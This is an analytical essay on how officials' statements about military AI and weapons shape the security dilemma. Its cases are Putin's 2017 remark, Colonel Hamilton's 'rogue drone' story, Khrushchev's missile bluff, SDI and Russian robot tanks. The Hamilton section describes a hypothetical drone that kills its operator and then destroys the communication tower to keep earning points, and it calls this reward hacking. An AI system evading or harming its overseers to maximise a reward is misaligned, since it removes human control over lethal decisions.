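| **Arm** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, but each does worst if it holds back while the other arms. If *p* is the chance that the other state will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

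Suppose a state is 75% confident that its rival will hold back. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 3 and arming 2.75, so the state holds back. Then one of the rival's generals gives a speech about fleets of autonomous drones, and the state's confidence falls to 60%. Restraint now has an expected payoff of 2.4 and arming 2.6. The state arms, although it still thinks its rival will probably hold back and would still prefer that both did. The rival sees the new weapons, loses confidence and arms as well, so each ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

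For confidence to fall this far, a state that means to arm must be twice as likely to give the speech as one that means to hold back. For example, 80% of states that meant to arm might give such a speech, and 40% of states that meant to hold back. The speech changes a listening state's decision only if that state began between two-thirds and 80% confident. A state that began at 95% would fall only to about 90% and still hold back, while one that began at 50% would already be arming.

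Jervis's first variable affects the payoff for being the only one to hold back. If offence had such an advantage that this payoff was −4, the state would hold back only if it were at least about 86% confident that its rival would too, so it would have armed before the general spoke. If strong defences raised the payoff to 1, the state would need only 50% confidence and would hold back even after the speech.

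This assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If one of them wanted territory that it could seize only by arming alone, that outcome might be worth 5 to it, more than mutual restraint. It would then do better to arm no matter what it expected its rival to do. Speeches that raised or lowered its trust in its rival could not change that choice, but a threat that made the seizure look hopeless might.

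According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arms races that fit the first version of the game, which it calls trust dilemmas, are relatively common between states. States seldom resolve these dilemmas by letting each other check for compliance, and *The Manhattan Trap* explains why using the work of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Inspecting a weapon's code, for example, would reveal too much.

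Yoder and Haynes simulated the security dilemma in laboratory experiments. Participants cooperated less than the underlying model predicted, and whether reassurance worked depended heavily on the initial level of trust. A promise of restraint may therefore work best between governments that already partly trust each other.

### Evidence from China and the United States

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States to compare how each public judged the other country. Both publics showed the pattern that the security dilemma implies, in which people act for what they see as defensive reasons and don't realize how the other side sees them. The pattern was especially strong among Chinese respondents.

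The experiments also tested a popular remedy, seeing the situation from the other side's point of view. This changed the policies that respondents preferred, but often led them towards escalation. One possible reason, based on the game, is that a person who imagines the rival's point of view may realize that the rival is frightened and likely to arm, which lowers *p*. Abbe (2026) reviews psychological research in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, and similarly concludes that taking the adversary's perspective can make security-dilemma thinking worse when threat perceptions are already high. Abbe recommends that officials actively look for information that could prove their assumptions wrong, since imagination alone may only reinforce them.

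Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023, prompting respondents to consider other factors that scholars expect to ease the dilemma. These included Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive forces, trade ties and nuclear weapons. None readily reduced respondents' sense of threat. Reading about such factors in a survey is a weak substitute for living with them, so the result does not show that Jervis was wrong about states. But it suggests that an American official could do little to calm the Chinese public by explaining that a new drone is only for defence.

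These experiments concerned rivalry in general. The broadest evidence on military AI comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). For that paper, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in January 2026 in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States but not Russia. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country.

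Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what they had expected. Each additional point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 points more support (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12). This association was modest compared with those for perceived benefits (0.45) and hawkish views (0.17). One interpretation they offer is the security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous may expect adversaries to use it and may want their own forces to have it too.

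Each person took the survey only once, so it cannot show that fear caused the support. People who follow AI closely may think AI is important and so rate both its risks and its military uses highly. Some respondents may tend to pick high numbers whatever the question. The risk questions covered lost jobs, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity, so none of them measured fear of a foreign army.

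Other results from the same survey only partly fit the security dilemma. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. But trust in China had no clear association with support in any country, even Taiwan. People with more confidence in international rules and institutions were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected more support from those who thought these institutions were failing.

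Testing cause requires randomly varying what people hear, as *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) did in a study of 2,500 Americans. Learning that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for developing them. This is the best direct evidence that news of a foreign programme can make people want one of their own. But fear may be only part of the explanation, since few Americans would feel threatened by an ally's weapons. The news may also make such weapons seem normal, or make a country without them seem backward.

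In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed once respondents considered another country working on them. The adversary's identity may matter less to opinions about using such weapons. Rosendorf and colleagues' *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* found that the type of adversary had no significant effect on support in preregistered experiments in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

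These surveys did not include the people who decide what to build. Kertzer compared elites and publics across 162 pairs of experimental treatments and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two make decisions, so the surveys are some guide to how leaders would respond. But leaders usually decide in groups. Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less in response to new information. A single speech may therefore affect a committee in Beijing less than a sentence in a questionnaire affects one respondent.

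### The dispute over "arms race" language

In *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It* (2023), Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto argued that officials' language is part of what makes military AI dangerous. *Strategic stability* roughly means that no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. In their view, AI's effect on it depends both on the technology and on what policymakers believe about the technology and other states' plans for using it. They compared official American and Russian statements and found that each side had presented the other's AI capabilities as a threat, against a background of distrust.

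Official statements are good evidence of how governments talk, but they do not show whether this changed what either government built. The technology also limits how much officials' wording can matter. If AI could find every submarine, nuclear powers would have reason to worry however carefully they spoke.

Paul Scharre argued in the 2019 Foreign Affairs essay *Killer Apps* that the real danger was the perception of an AI "arms race", because it would prompt every country to rush unsafe AI systems into use. A general who expects the enemy to have autonomous drones next year has a reason to cut short the tests that would reveal how the general's own drones fail.

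Scharre also considers the phrase "arms race" inaccurate and sees something closer to an ordinary security dilemma. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* summarizes his argument that AI is a general-purpose technology that nobody can count like missiles, and that military spending on it falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks a true arms race. Rendall and colleagues have a similar worry about AI far more capable than humans. They think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it, and that the United States should avoid provoking a race.

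Other scholars give words a much smaller role. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always leads them to compete. If this is right, Chinese planners would have pursued military AI even if no American had ever talked about a race. In *Racing toward Tragedy?*, Liff and Ikenberry attribute military competition in Asia partly to the security dilemma and partly to conflicts of interest, such as disputes over territory. China and the United States would still disagree about Taiwan if their officials chose gentler words. The two countries may also be modernizing in parallel, each buying autonomous systems mainly because the technology has become available.

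If talk of a race matters in itself, rivals should react to alarming speeches even when they come with no new money or weapons. If only programmes matter, rivals should react just as strongly to a new drone fleet whether or not its owner mentions it. Officials usually announce a programme and talk about competition in the same speech, so historical cases rarely show clearly which one rivals reacted to.

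These countries probably compete mainly because of clashing interests and real programmes. Officials' statements seem more likely to influence how fast they build, how much testing they skip and whether they are willing to negotiate. The evidence on negotiation is mildly encouraging. In the study by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, competition from other countries did not affect Americans' support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, even though news of foreign programmes made them more willing to build the weapons.

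## Offhand remarks and later corrections

An *offhand remark* is an unscripted claim about military AI that an official makes without agency clearance, such as a colonel's anecdote on a conference stage or a president's aside to schoolchildren. Foreign newspapers can print a startling remark before the speaker's press office has heard of it.

Foreign analysts can find it hard to tell an offhand remark from a leak, a trial balloon or a misquotation. In a leak, an insider passes on something the government wanted to keep secret. In a trial balloon, a government floats an idea to see how people react, often through someone it can disown. In a misquotation, the speaker never said the words. An analyst who mistakes an offhand remark for a leak will look for a secret programme that may not exist.

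### Why an unguarded remark might persuade

Offhand remarks could matter more than prepared ones because they look like what Jervis calls indices, which are evidence that seems hard to manipulate. Speechwriters and lawyers have not edited them, so a foreign reader may take them as showing what the government really thinks or does.

One objection is that speakers can fake carelessness and even rehearse a slip of the tongue. Another is that professional analysts discount loose talk and compare it with what armed forces do. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military, did this when he told Fox News that Russia had made some of its statements on AI before invading Ukraine, and that it was fighting a "very much manpower intensive" war.

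Another flaw in the argument is that a sincere remark can still be inaccurate. Staff who review a speech may add spin, but they also catch mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of prepared claims are deceptive and 2% of the rest are wrong by accident, while 5% of offhand claims are deceptive and 30% of the rest are wrong by accident. About 69% of the prepared claims would then be true, compared with about 67% of the offhand ones. A rival could therefore be right to think an offhand remark more honest and still have no better reason to believe it.

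Press coverage probably makes this worse. Foreign newspapers print officers' surprising remarks rather than their many dull, accurate answers, and a remark may be surprising because it is wrong.

### Putin's talk to schoolchildren

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, President Vladimir Putin held a televised "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region on choosing a career. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), organizers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. In his opening remarks, Putin told the pupils he would not "stick to a particular logic" and listed promising fields such as space exploration, transport and biology. He spoke of foreign competitors but said he did not mean enemies.

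The opening remarks did not mention AI. Later in the session, Putin said that whoever became the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, according to the AAP wire report *Putin* (2017). GantNews reported that he promised that if Russia came to lead in AI, it would share the technology with the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear technology. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender.

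The remark only loosely fits the definition of offhand. Putin seems to have been speaking freely, but a president doesn't need an agency to clear his remarks, and his staff had planned the event around new technology. A foreign analyst could reasonably have suspected that he had planned to say something about AI.

People soon quoted Putin's sentence about ruling the world without the rest of his remarks. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some outlets had presented it as a Russian plan to take over the world. Within days WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* opened with it, joking that Putin had given students "tips on planetary domination". Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, began *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*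 (2018) by crediting Putin with bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics". His opening included Putin's remarks on AI's opportunities and threats and on ruling the world, but not those on monopoly or sharing. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues were still using the sentence in 2025.

Western readers clearly noticed the remark, but it gave them little to believe or doubt, because Putin made a prediction about AI and did not claim that Russia had any particular weapon. The leader of a country far behind in AI would have had as much reason to make that prediction to a million pupils as the leader of a country far ahead, so the remark showed that Putin thought AI important but revealed almost nothing about Russian forces. East-West Digital News' *Putin to Russian students* was more useful because it also gave the analyst Gregory Allen's account of Russia's remotely operated robots and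 its plans for 2025. Nearly nine years after the lesson, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) described Russia as moving "incrementally" towards autonomous decision-making.

Whether the remark sounded hostile depended on how much of it a reader saw. On its own, the sentence could pass for an ambition to dominate, but read with the passage on monopoly, it sounds more like the worry of a country that expects somebody else to win. The promise to share was easy to make, since Russia would have to keep it only if it took the lead, and even then nobody could enforce it. The passage on monopoly proved a better guide to what Putin would say later. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reported that in a formal conference speech in November 2023, he warned against a Western monopoly and promised a more ambitious Russian AI strategy.

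By then, Putin's words on AI could quickly become official material in Russia. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) describes a school lesson built on quotations from another of his speeches, including the claim that AI is "impossible to ban". This gives foreign governments some reason to take note of what he says about AI, even when he is talking to children.

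There is no evidence that Putin's 2017 remark changed American military planning. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, and it started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, in April 2017, five months before the remark. Many of the writers who quoted Putin to show that AI mattered already thought so. The remark may have made it a little easier to win an audience or a budget, but nobody has shown that it made any programme larger.

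### Colonel Hamilton's rogue drone

In the second case, the speaker was much more junior and his claim much more specific. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of just under 70 speakers at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) summarized his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

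In their account, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on whether to strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then took away points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

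In an invented example, ten sites are worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. A drone that obeys scores 60, while one that kills the operator and attacks every site scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator would cut that second score to 50, but a drone that destroyed the tower instead and attacked every site would still score 100. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that a system earns its score in a way its designers did not intend.

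Hamilton's story makes sense only if the drone could attack unless the operator forbade it. If it needed approval before each attack, killing the operator would have gained it nothing, because a dead operator could not approve a strike. His published remarks leave unclear which rule applied, a gap that a careful reader might have noticed.

At the start of June, *The Guardian* covered the story and *Vice* ran the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". A screenshot of the *Vice* article was on Instagram by 2 June, according to Dillard's *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023).

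The Air Force denied the story the same day. Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported that its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said the service had run no such simulation and Hamilton's comments were probably "taken out of context". Also on 2 June, the Society added a notice to its website. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reported that Hamilton admitted in the notice that he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

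Stefanek suggested that others had taken Hamilton's words out of context, whereas Hamilton said that he had misspoken. The published quotation, "We were training it in simulation", supports Hamilton's version. A suspicious foreign reader could have treated this slight mismatch as a sign of a cover-up, though a simpler explanation is that both men were answering reporters in a hurry.

### What a denial is worth to a rival

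A correction is also an official statement, and a rival has to consider that an air force might deny a real test to avoid embarrassment. Suppose a Chinese analyst hears Hamilton's story and thinks there is a 50% chance that the test happened. If the analyst expects the Air Force to deny a real test 90% of the time and a false story every time, the denial lowers the estimate only to about 47%.

The denial is stronger evidence if lying is risky. Engineers would have known about a real test, and any of them could have told Congress or a reporter. If the analyst thinks that, given this risk, the Air Force would deny a real test only 40% of the time, the estimated probability that the test was real falls to about 29%. The same correction can therefore reassure an analyst who thinks American officials usually get caught when they lie, but have almost no effect on one who thinks they usually get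 away with it.

Rivals face the same difficulty when an official softens a remark without withdrawing it, as Admiral Samuel Paparo did when he later qualified what he had said in an interview about a drone "hellscape" in the Taiwan Strait. They have to decide whether the second version is more accurate or only more diplomatic.

### How far the correction travelled

A correction can work only on people who see it. People kept sharing the drone story online after Hamilton's clarification, according to Reuters' fact check *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (June 2023). The most detailed evidence on foreign media comes from SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023), which found that dozens of Balkan outlets had carried the story and that many left out the correction. Some outlets published the correction as a new article and left the old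 one online unchanged, so a reader searching for the story could find either.

One of these outlets, the regional service of the Russian state broadcaster RT, ran a headline describing an "(Un)successful US Air Force experiment" in which AI had killed a drone operator. SEE Check did not name RT among the outlets that added the denial. RT's coverage is weak evidence of a Russian campaign, because commercial outlets in Serbia, Bosnia and Croatia ran similar headlines. It is even weaker evidence of Russian military thinking, since the service was writing for Balkan readers.

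The clearest Chinese-language examples come from Taiwan. On the afternoon of 2 June, before dawn in Washington, the Central News Agency's *美空軍模擬AI操控無人機 為完成任務竟殺死操作員* (2023) reported the simulation as real, noting that neither the Air Force nor the Society had answered *The Guardian*'s questions. Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking site, later labelled the story untrue and quoted the Society's notice. Both versions were therefore available in Chinese, but Taiwanese coverage does not show how mainland Chinese newspapers handled either.

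Military analysts were better placed than the general public to learn of the correction, because specialist outlets that a foreign air force would probably follow covered it prominently. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) led with the denial, and The War Zone put the retraction in a new headline, *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*.

### Looking for an effect in Beijing and Moscow

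Even a rival that believed Hamilton's story would not necessarily have felt more threatened. The story implied that the Air Force was training armed AI, which is alarming, but also that the AI did not work properly. A rival might find that comforting, unless it feared that a faulty drone could start a fight by accident. Hamilton told the story to argue that nobody should discuss AI without discussing ethics. In the same talk, he described work on robot F-16s that could dogfight. A foreign air force had more reason to care about those real aircraft than about the imaginary drone.

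Chinese military writers had many opportunities to take up the story. NDU Press (2025) counted about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper. Of these, 132 dealt with military AI, including 40 on decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons. But Xi had referred to military AI at the Communist Party congress in October 2022, so Chinese officers had a strong reason to write about it before Hamilton spoke.

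Some Chinese experts share the fear in Hamilton's story. Bresnick's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles, most by authors linked to the PLA or the defence industry. Many worried that people would lose control of autonomous systems or that AI would show "unexpected behavior". Bresnick did not mention Hamilton, and Chinese experts were discussing the problems of military AI before Hamilton spoke; CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Bresnick also cautioned that the articles he reviewed were not authoritative PLA guidance, and saw no indication that Beijing would soon change how it manages crises.

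The Russian evidence has a similar timing problem. On 4 May, almost three weeks before the London conference, Bendett (2023) reported in *Russian military debates AI development and use* that Russia's defence ministry already treated keeping a human in the loop as its guiding approach to AI research. If a Russian general had praised human control that June, the speech would not have shown that Hamilton's remarks had frightened anyone.

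No known evidence shows that Hamilton's remark changed planning in either country. A PLA article citing the story as a reason for new controls on drones would be some evidence, and a resulting change in training or purchases would be stronger evidence. Chinese writers do cite formal American statements in this way. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* quotes an author at a Chinese defence electronics company who argued that China "urgently needs to catch up", citing the Pentagon's "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to keep America's military lead through new technology.

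Rivals can also now watch real tests. In July 2026 an AI-enabled Air Force drone, the YFQ-44A, found and targeted a simulated threat and then launched a missile under human supervision, according to the OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026). Foreign planners can learn more about how far American military autonomy has come from that launch than from Hamilton's story, although they can't tell from it how much the human supervisor could have stopped.

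## Exaggerating one's own weapons

Officials can exaggerate their own weapons by bluffing or by overpromising. A *bluff* is a claim that a weapon exists or works when it does not, such as a leader's claim that factories are already mass-producing missiles when they are not. An *overpromise* is a forecast that a weapon will exist or work that turns out to be far too optimistic. A president who predicts that scientists will one day make missiles useless may sincerely believe it.

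A rival can expose a bluff about an existing weapon as soon as it has a good enough spy or satellite, because the claim is already false. An overpromise about a future weapon can stay plausible for much longer, because the failure may be ten years away and can't yet be observed. But an overpromise also gives the rival years to find an inexpensive countermeasure before the weapon arrives.

A rival that believes either kind of boast may be more cautious now, but it may also build weapons of its own, and once it learns the truth it has less reason to believe the next claim. The benefits tend to come before the harms. Suppose, hypothetically, that a boast benefits the speaker's country by 5 units a year for the four years before the rival discovers the truth, and that the weapons the rival built in response then harm the speaker's country by 3 units a year for 15 years. The country gains 20 units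 and loses 45. A leader who expects to leave office after five years might still boast, since successors would bear nearly all of the loss.

### Khrushchev's missiles

Cold War archives let researchers compare what Soviet leaders said about their missiles with what American analysts believed and what the Soviet Union had. On 26 August 1957, Moscow announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then claimed much more. He bragged that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. On 5 February 1959, he said the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles".

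*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection of declassified papers and histories from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), describes how far this was from the truth. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was a good rocket but a clumsy weapon, because crews could not keep it fuelled for long and it needed enormous support facilities. The Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location.

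American analysts noticed the boasts. In a propaganda report of 23 April 1959, the CIA (1959) searched Soviet broadcasts and military journals for clues about what "long-range" meant and whether production had begun. In June, CIA analysts assessed this work in a paper in which they accepted the claim of mass production as fact. Two years later, the CIA (1961) still included a section on "Pertinent Soviet Statements" in its discussion of how many missiles Moscow planned to build.

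The forecasts were badly wrong. The table compares an estimate that the American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960, including the Air Force's separate figures, with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

| | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
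| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Khrushchev's statements do not account for all of the overestimates. The analysts' first large forecast, of 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, dates from November 1957, more than a year before he spoke of mass production. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose chapter on the missile gap Bird and Bird reprint, found that Air Force analysts had earlier expected 500 Soviet bombers and, when the bombers failed to appear, used the same number for missiles. The bomber scare had drawn on a Soviet air show in July 1955, where American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers. The Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed. Some analysts later suspected that the same aircraft had flown past twice, though nobody has confirmed it.

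The forecasts fell after the 1959 speech. A panel of military and industry experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by that July. By August it had seen only 15, and it concluded that Moscow was not rushing. The analysts accepted Khrushchev's claim that production had started, but they relied heavily on test counts to judge the pace of production. This is consistent with Katagiri and Min's finding that Soviet actions influenced the White House more than Soviet words did.

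Domestic interests also affected estimates of Soviet missiles. In 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, expected the Soviets to have about 200 ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected about 50, which was still more than ten times the actual number.

### How the bluff ended

To prove that the missiles did not exist, American analysts had to search every place they might be. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, estimated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and he could find no trace of them. In August 1960, the first successful Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was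 a hoax. On 21 September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10 to 25 launchers.

The National Park Service gives a different chronology. It says U-2 photographs had already disproved the missile gap before the 1960 presidential election, and the government kept quiet to protect its sources. This is unlikely, because the declassified histories show that the U-2s had not photographed most of the areas where the missiles might have been.

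Washington then told Moscow what it knew, in a speech that Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave on 21 October 1961 with the approval of President Kennedy and the State Department. In the excerpts that Time printed, Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. He said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the speech was related to the Berlin crisis and to talks with NATO allies.

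By then the American build-up was well under way. Bird and Bird write that after the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic attack. Sputnik and the ICBM test would probably have caused much of this even if Khrushchev had said nothing afterwards, but his boasts helped American supporters of these programmes win the argument for them. The build-up continued after officials stopped believing in a Soviet lead. Gilpatric told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. In the October speech, he still announced faster deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and a larger production capacity for the Minuteman ICBM.

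Khrushchev gained little from his missile claims. His six-month ultimatum over Berlin lapsed when the NATO countries stood together. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) treats the claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain, and compares Soviet leaders' threats with their actual capabilities. A later CIA study listed the claims among several failed Soviet schemes, along with the 1962 attempt to put missiles in Cuba, which would have been a substitute for a crash ICBM programme. If that is right, the failure of the bluff may have contributed to Khrushchev's much more dangerous decision to send missiles to Cuba, although he also wanted to protect the island from invasion.

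### Reagan's missile shield

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars, was an overpromise. On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed research into a shield that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. He did not claim to have such a shield, and the United States never built one.

The Soviet leadership objected at once that Washington was trying to escape retaliation. Even a shield that stopped only a small share of missiles could help it do so. Suppose the Soviet Union had 1,000 missiles and the shield could stop 100. The shield would be almost useless against a full attack, but if the United States struck first and destroyed 900 missiles, it could stop the remaining 100. A weapon that Reagan described as purely defensive could therefore look like part of a plan to attack.

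In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, to examine what Soviet officials did in private. At first they did very little. Kataev's notes list about 20 meetings that the Soviet Military Industrial Commission planned for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not link the subject of any of them to Reagan's proposal. A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov later concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes of laser or other beam weapons before about 2000.

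Soviet weapons designers still saw an opportunity, and in July 1985 they won approval for two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. Most of the projects already existed, and one of the programmes included nearly every Soviet space launcher and satellite then in development, even the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the designers probably bundled the projects to get more reliable funding. The Soviet leadership had not decided to deploy any of the new defences and wanted only to have the necessary technology by 1995. A researcher who saw just the dates of Reagan's speech and the Soviet decision could easily mistake the result of this lobbying for a fearful response to the speech.

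SDI did more obvious harm to arms control. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit the shield. Two days after the summit ended, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, asked for faster work on countermeasures. By July 1987 Soviet engineers had a detailed list. They could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, spin the missile so that a laser could not stay on one spot, add decoys, or shoot at the satellites the shield would depend on. Most of these measures used proven technology and were fairly cheap.

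Because they had these plans, Soviet leaders felt safe enough to stop insisting on limits to SDI, and in 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. They never deployed the missile countermeasures on that list.

Podvig's documents make it hard to believe that SDI played a large role in ending the Cold War, although some Americans credit it with forcing the Soviet Union to give in. Moscow returned to arms talks before its military and defence industry had specifically considered SDI in their internal estimates. Few of its projects in response were new, so they probably did not measurably strain the Soviet economy. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Kataev's papers cannot show everything Gorbachev privately feared, but they are much better evidence than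 either side's public speeches.

The promised shield, which was never built, was also supposed to convince Moscow that investing in missiles was pointless. Podvig (2013) found that it had "exactly the opposite effect", since Soviet designers started several projects for missiles that could get past it. One was a gliding warhead called Albatros. They flight-tested it in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, when officials presented it as an answer to a newer American missile defence.

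### Robot tanks in Syria and Ukraine

Russian officials have made many claims about robotic weapons since then, and Russian specialists have sometimes corrected them. In May 2018, the Russian military revealed that it had tested the Uran-9 in combat in Syria, according to The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*. The Uran-9 is a small uncrewed tank armed with a cannon and missiles. An operator controls it by radio, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

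A month earlier, Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at a defence ministry institute, had reported on the tests at a naval academy conference in St Petersburg. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports that operators could control the vehicle from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings, and that they briefly lost control of it 17 times. Task & Purpose puts the intended range at 1.8 miles (2.9 kilometres) and also reports faults in the targeting system and delays in firing the weapons.

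Anisimov's report deserves more trust than the announcement because it admits failure. It also shows that the ministry's own specialists knew about the faults before the ministry publicized the tests. The American Foreign Policy Council says the Uran-9 impressed the international military community when Russia first unveiled it. After Anisimov's findings became public, foreign planners had little reason to prepare for Russian robot tanks in the near future, though Russia later adopted the vehicle and could still fix its faults.

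The next claim came from Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of Russia's space agency who held no defence post but was leading a group of military advisers in occupied Ukraine. On 2 February 2023, he announced that Marker robots had arrived in the Donbas region. Ukrainska Pravda's *Former head of Russian Space Corporation sends Russian combat "robots" to Donbas* (2023) reported that there were four, and that Russians claimed the robots could destroy American Abrams and German Leopard tanks. The Debrief's *Russia Wants To Use Robotic Tanks To Combat Advanced Western Armor* noted that Western governments had just promised Ukraine more than 100 modern tanks.

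Rogozin himself said the robots were unfinished, as his team was only starting to load images of targets, work out how the robots would fight as a group and install anti-tank weapons. The Modern War Institute at West Point noted that Russian state media had spent about four years advertising Marker as proof of the country's advanced research. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, said in Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool* that a scouting role was more plausible than a direct fight with "two of the most powerful tanks in the world".

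If Rogozin hoped to frighten Western governments out of sending tanks, he failed. Ukraine received Leopards within weeks and Abrams later that year. He may have cared more about Russian viewers, who had just heard that better enemy tanks were coming.

### Poseidon and the nuclear-testing order

Poseidon is a giant nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The public first learned of it in November 2015, when Russian television showed a page about the weapon, then called Status-6, during a report on a meeting between Putin and his generals. The Kremlin called the broadcast an accident, but many foreign analysts suspected a deliberate leak. Either explanation made the page seem more revealing than an ordinary press release.

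The American government took the weapon seriously. In its Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018, a month before Putin presented the weapon publicly, the Pentagon listed a Russian "undersea autonomous torpedo" among the new systems that Moscow was developing. A torpedo that crosses an ocean without a radio link has to steer itself, but if officers choose its target before launch, it is not an autonomous weapon as defined above. A reader who missed this distinction might take "autonomous" to mean that Russia had handed a nuclear decision to a machine.

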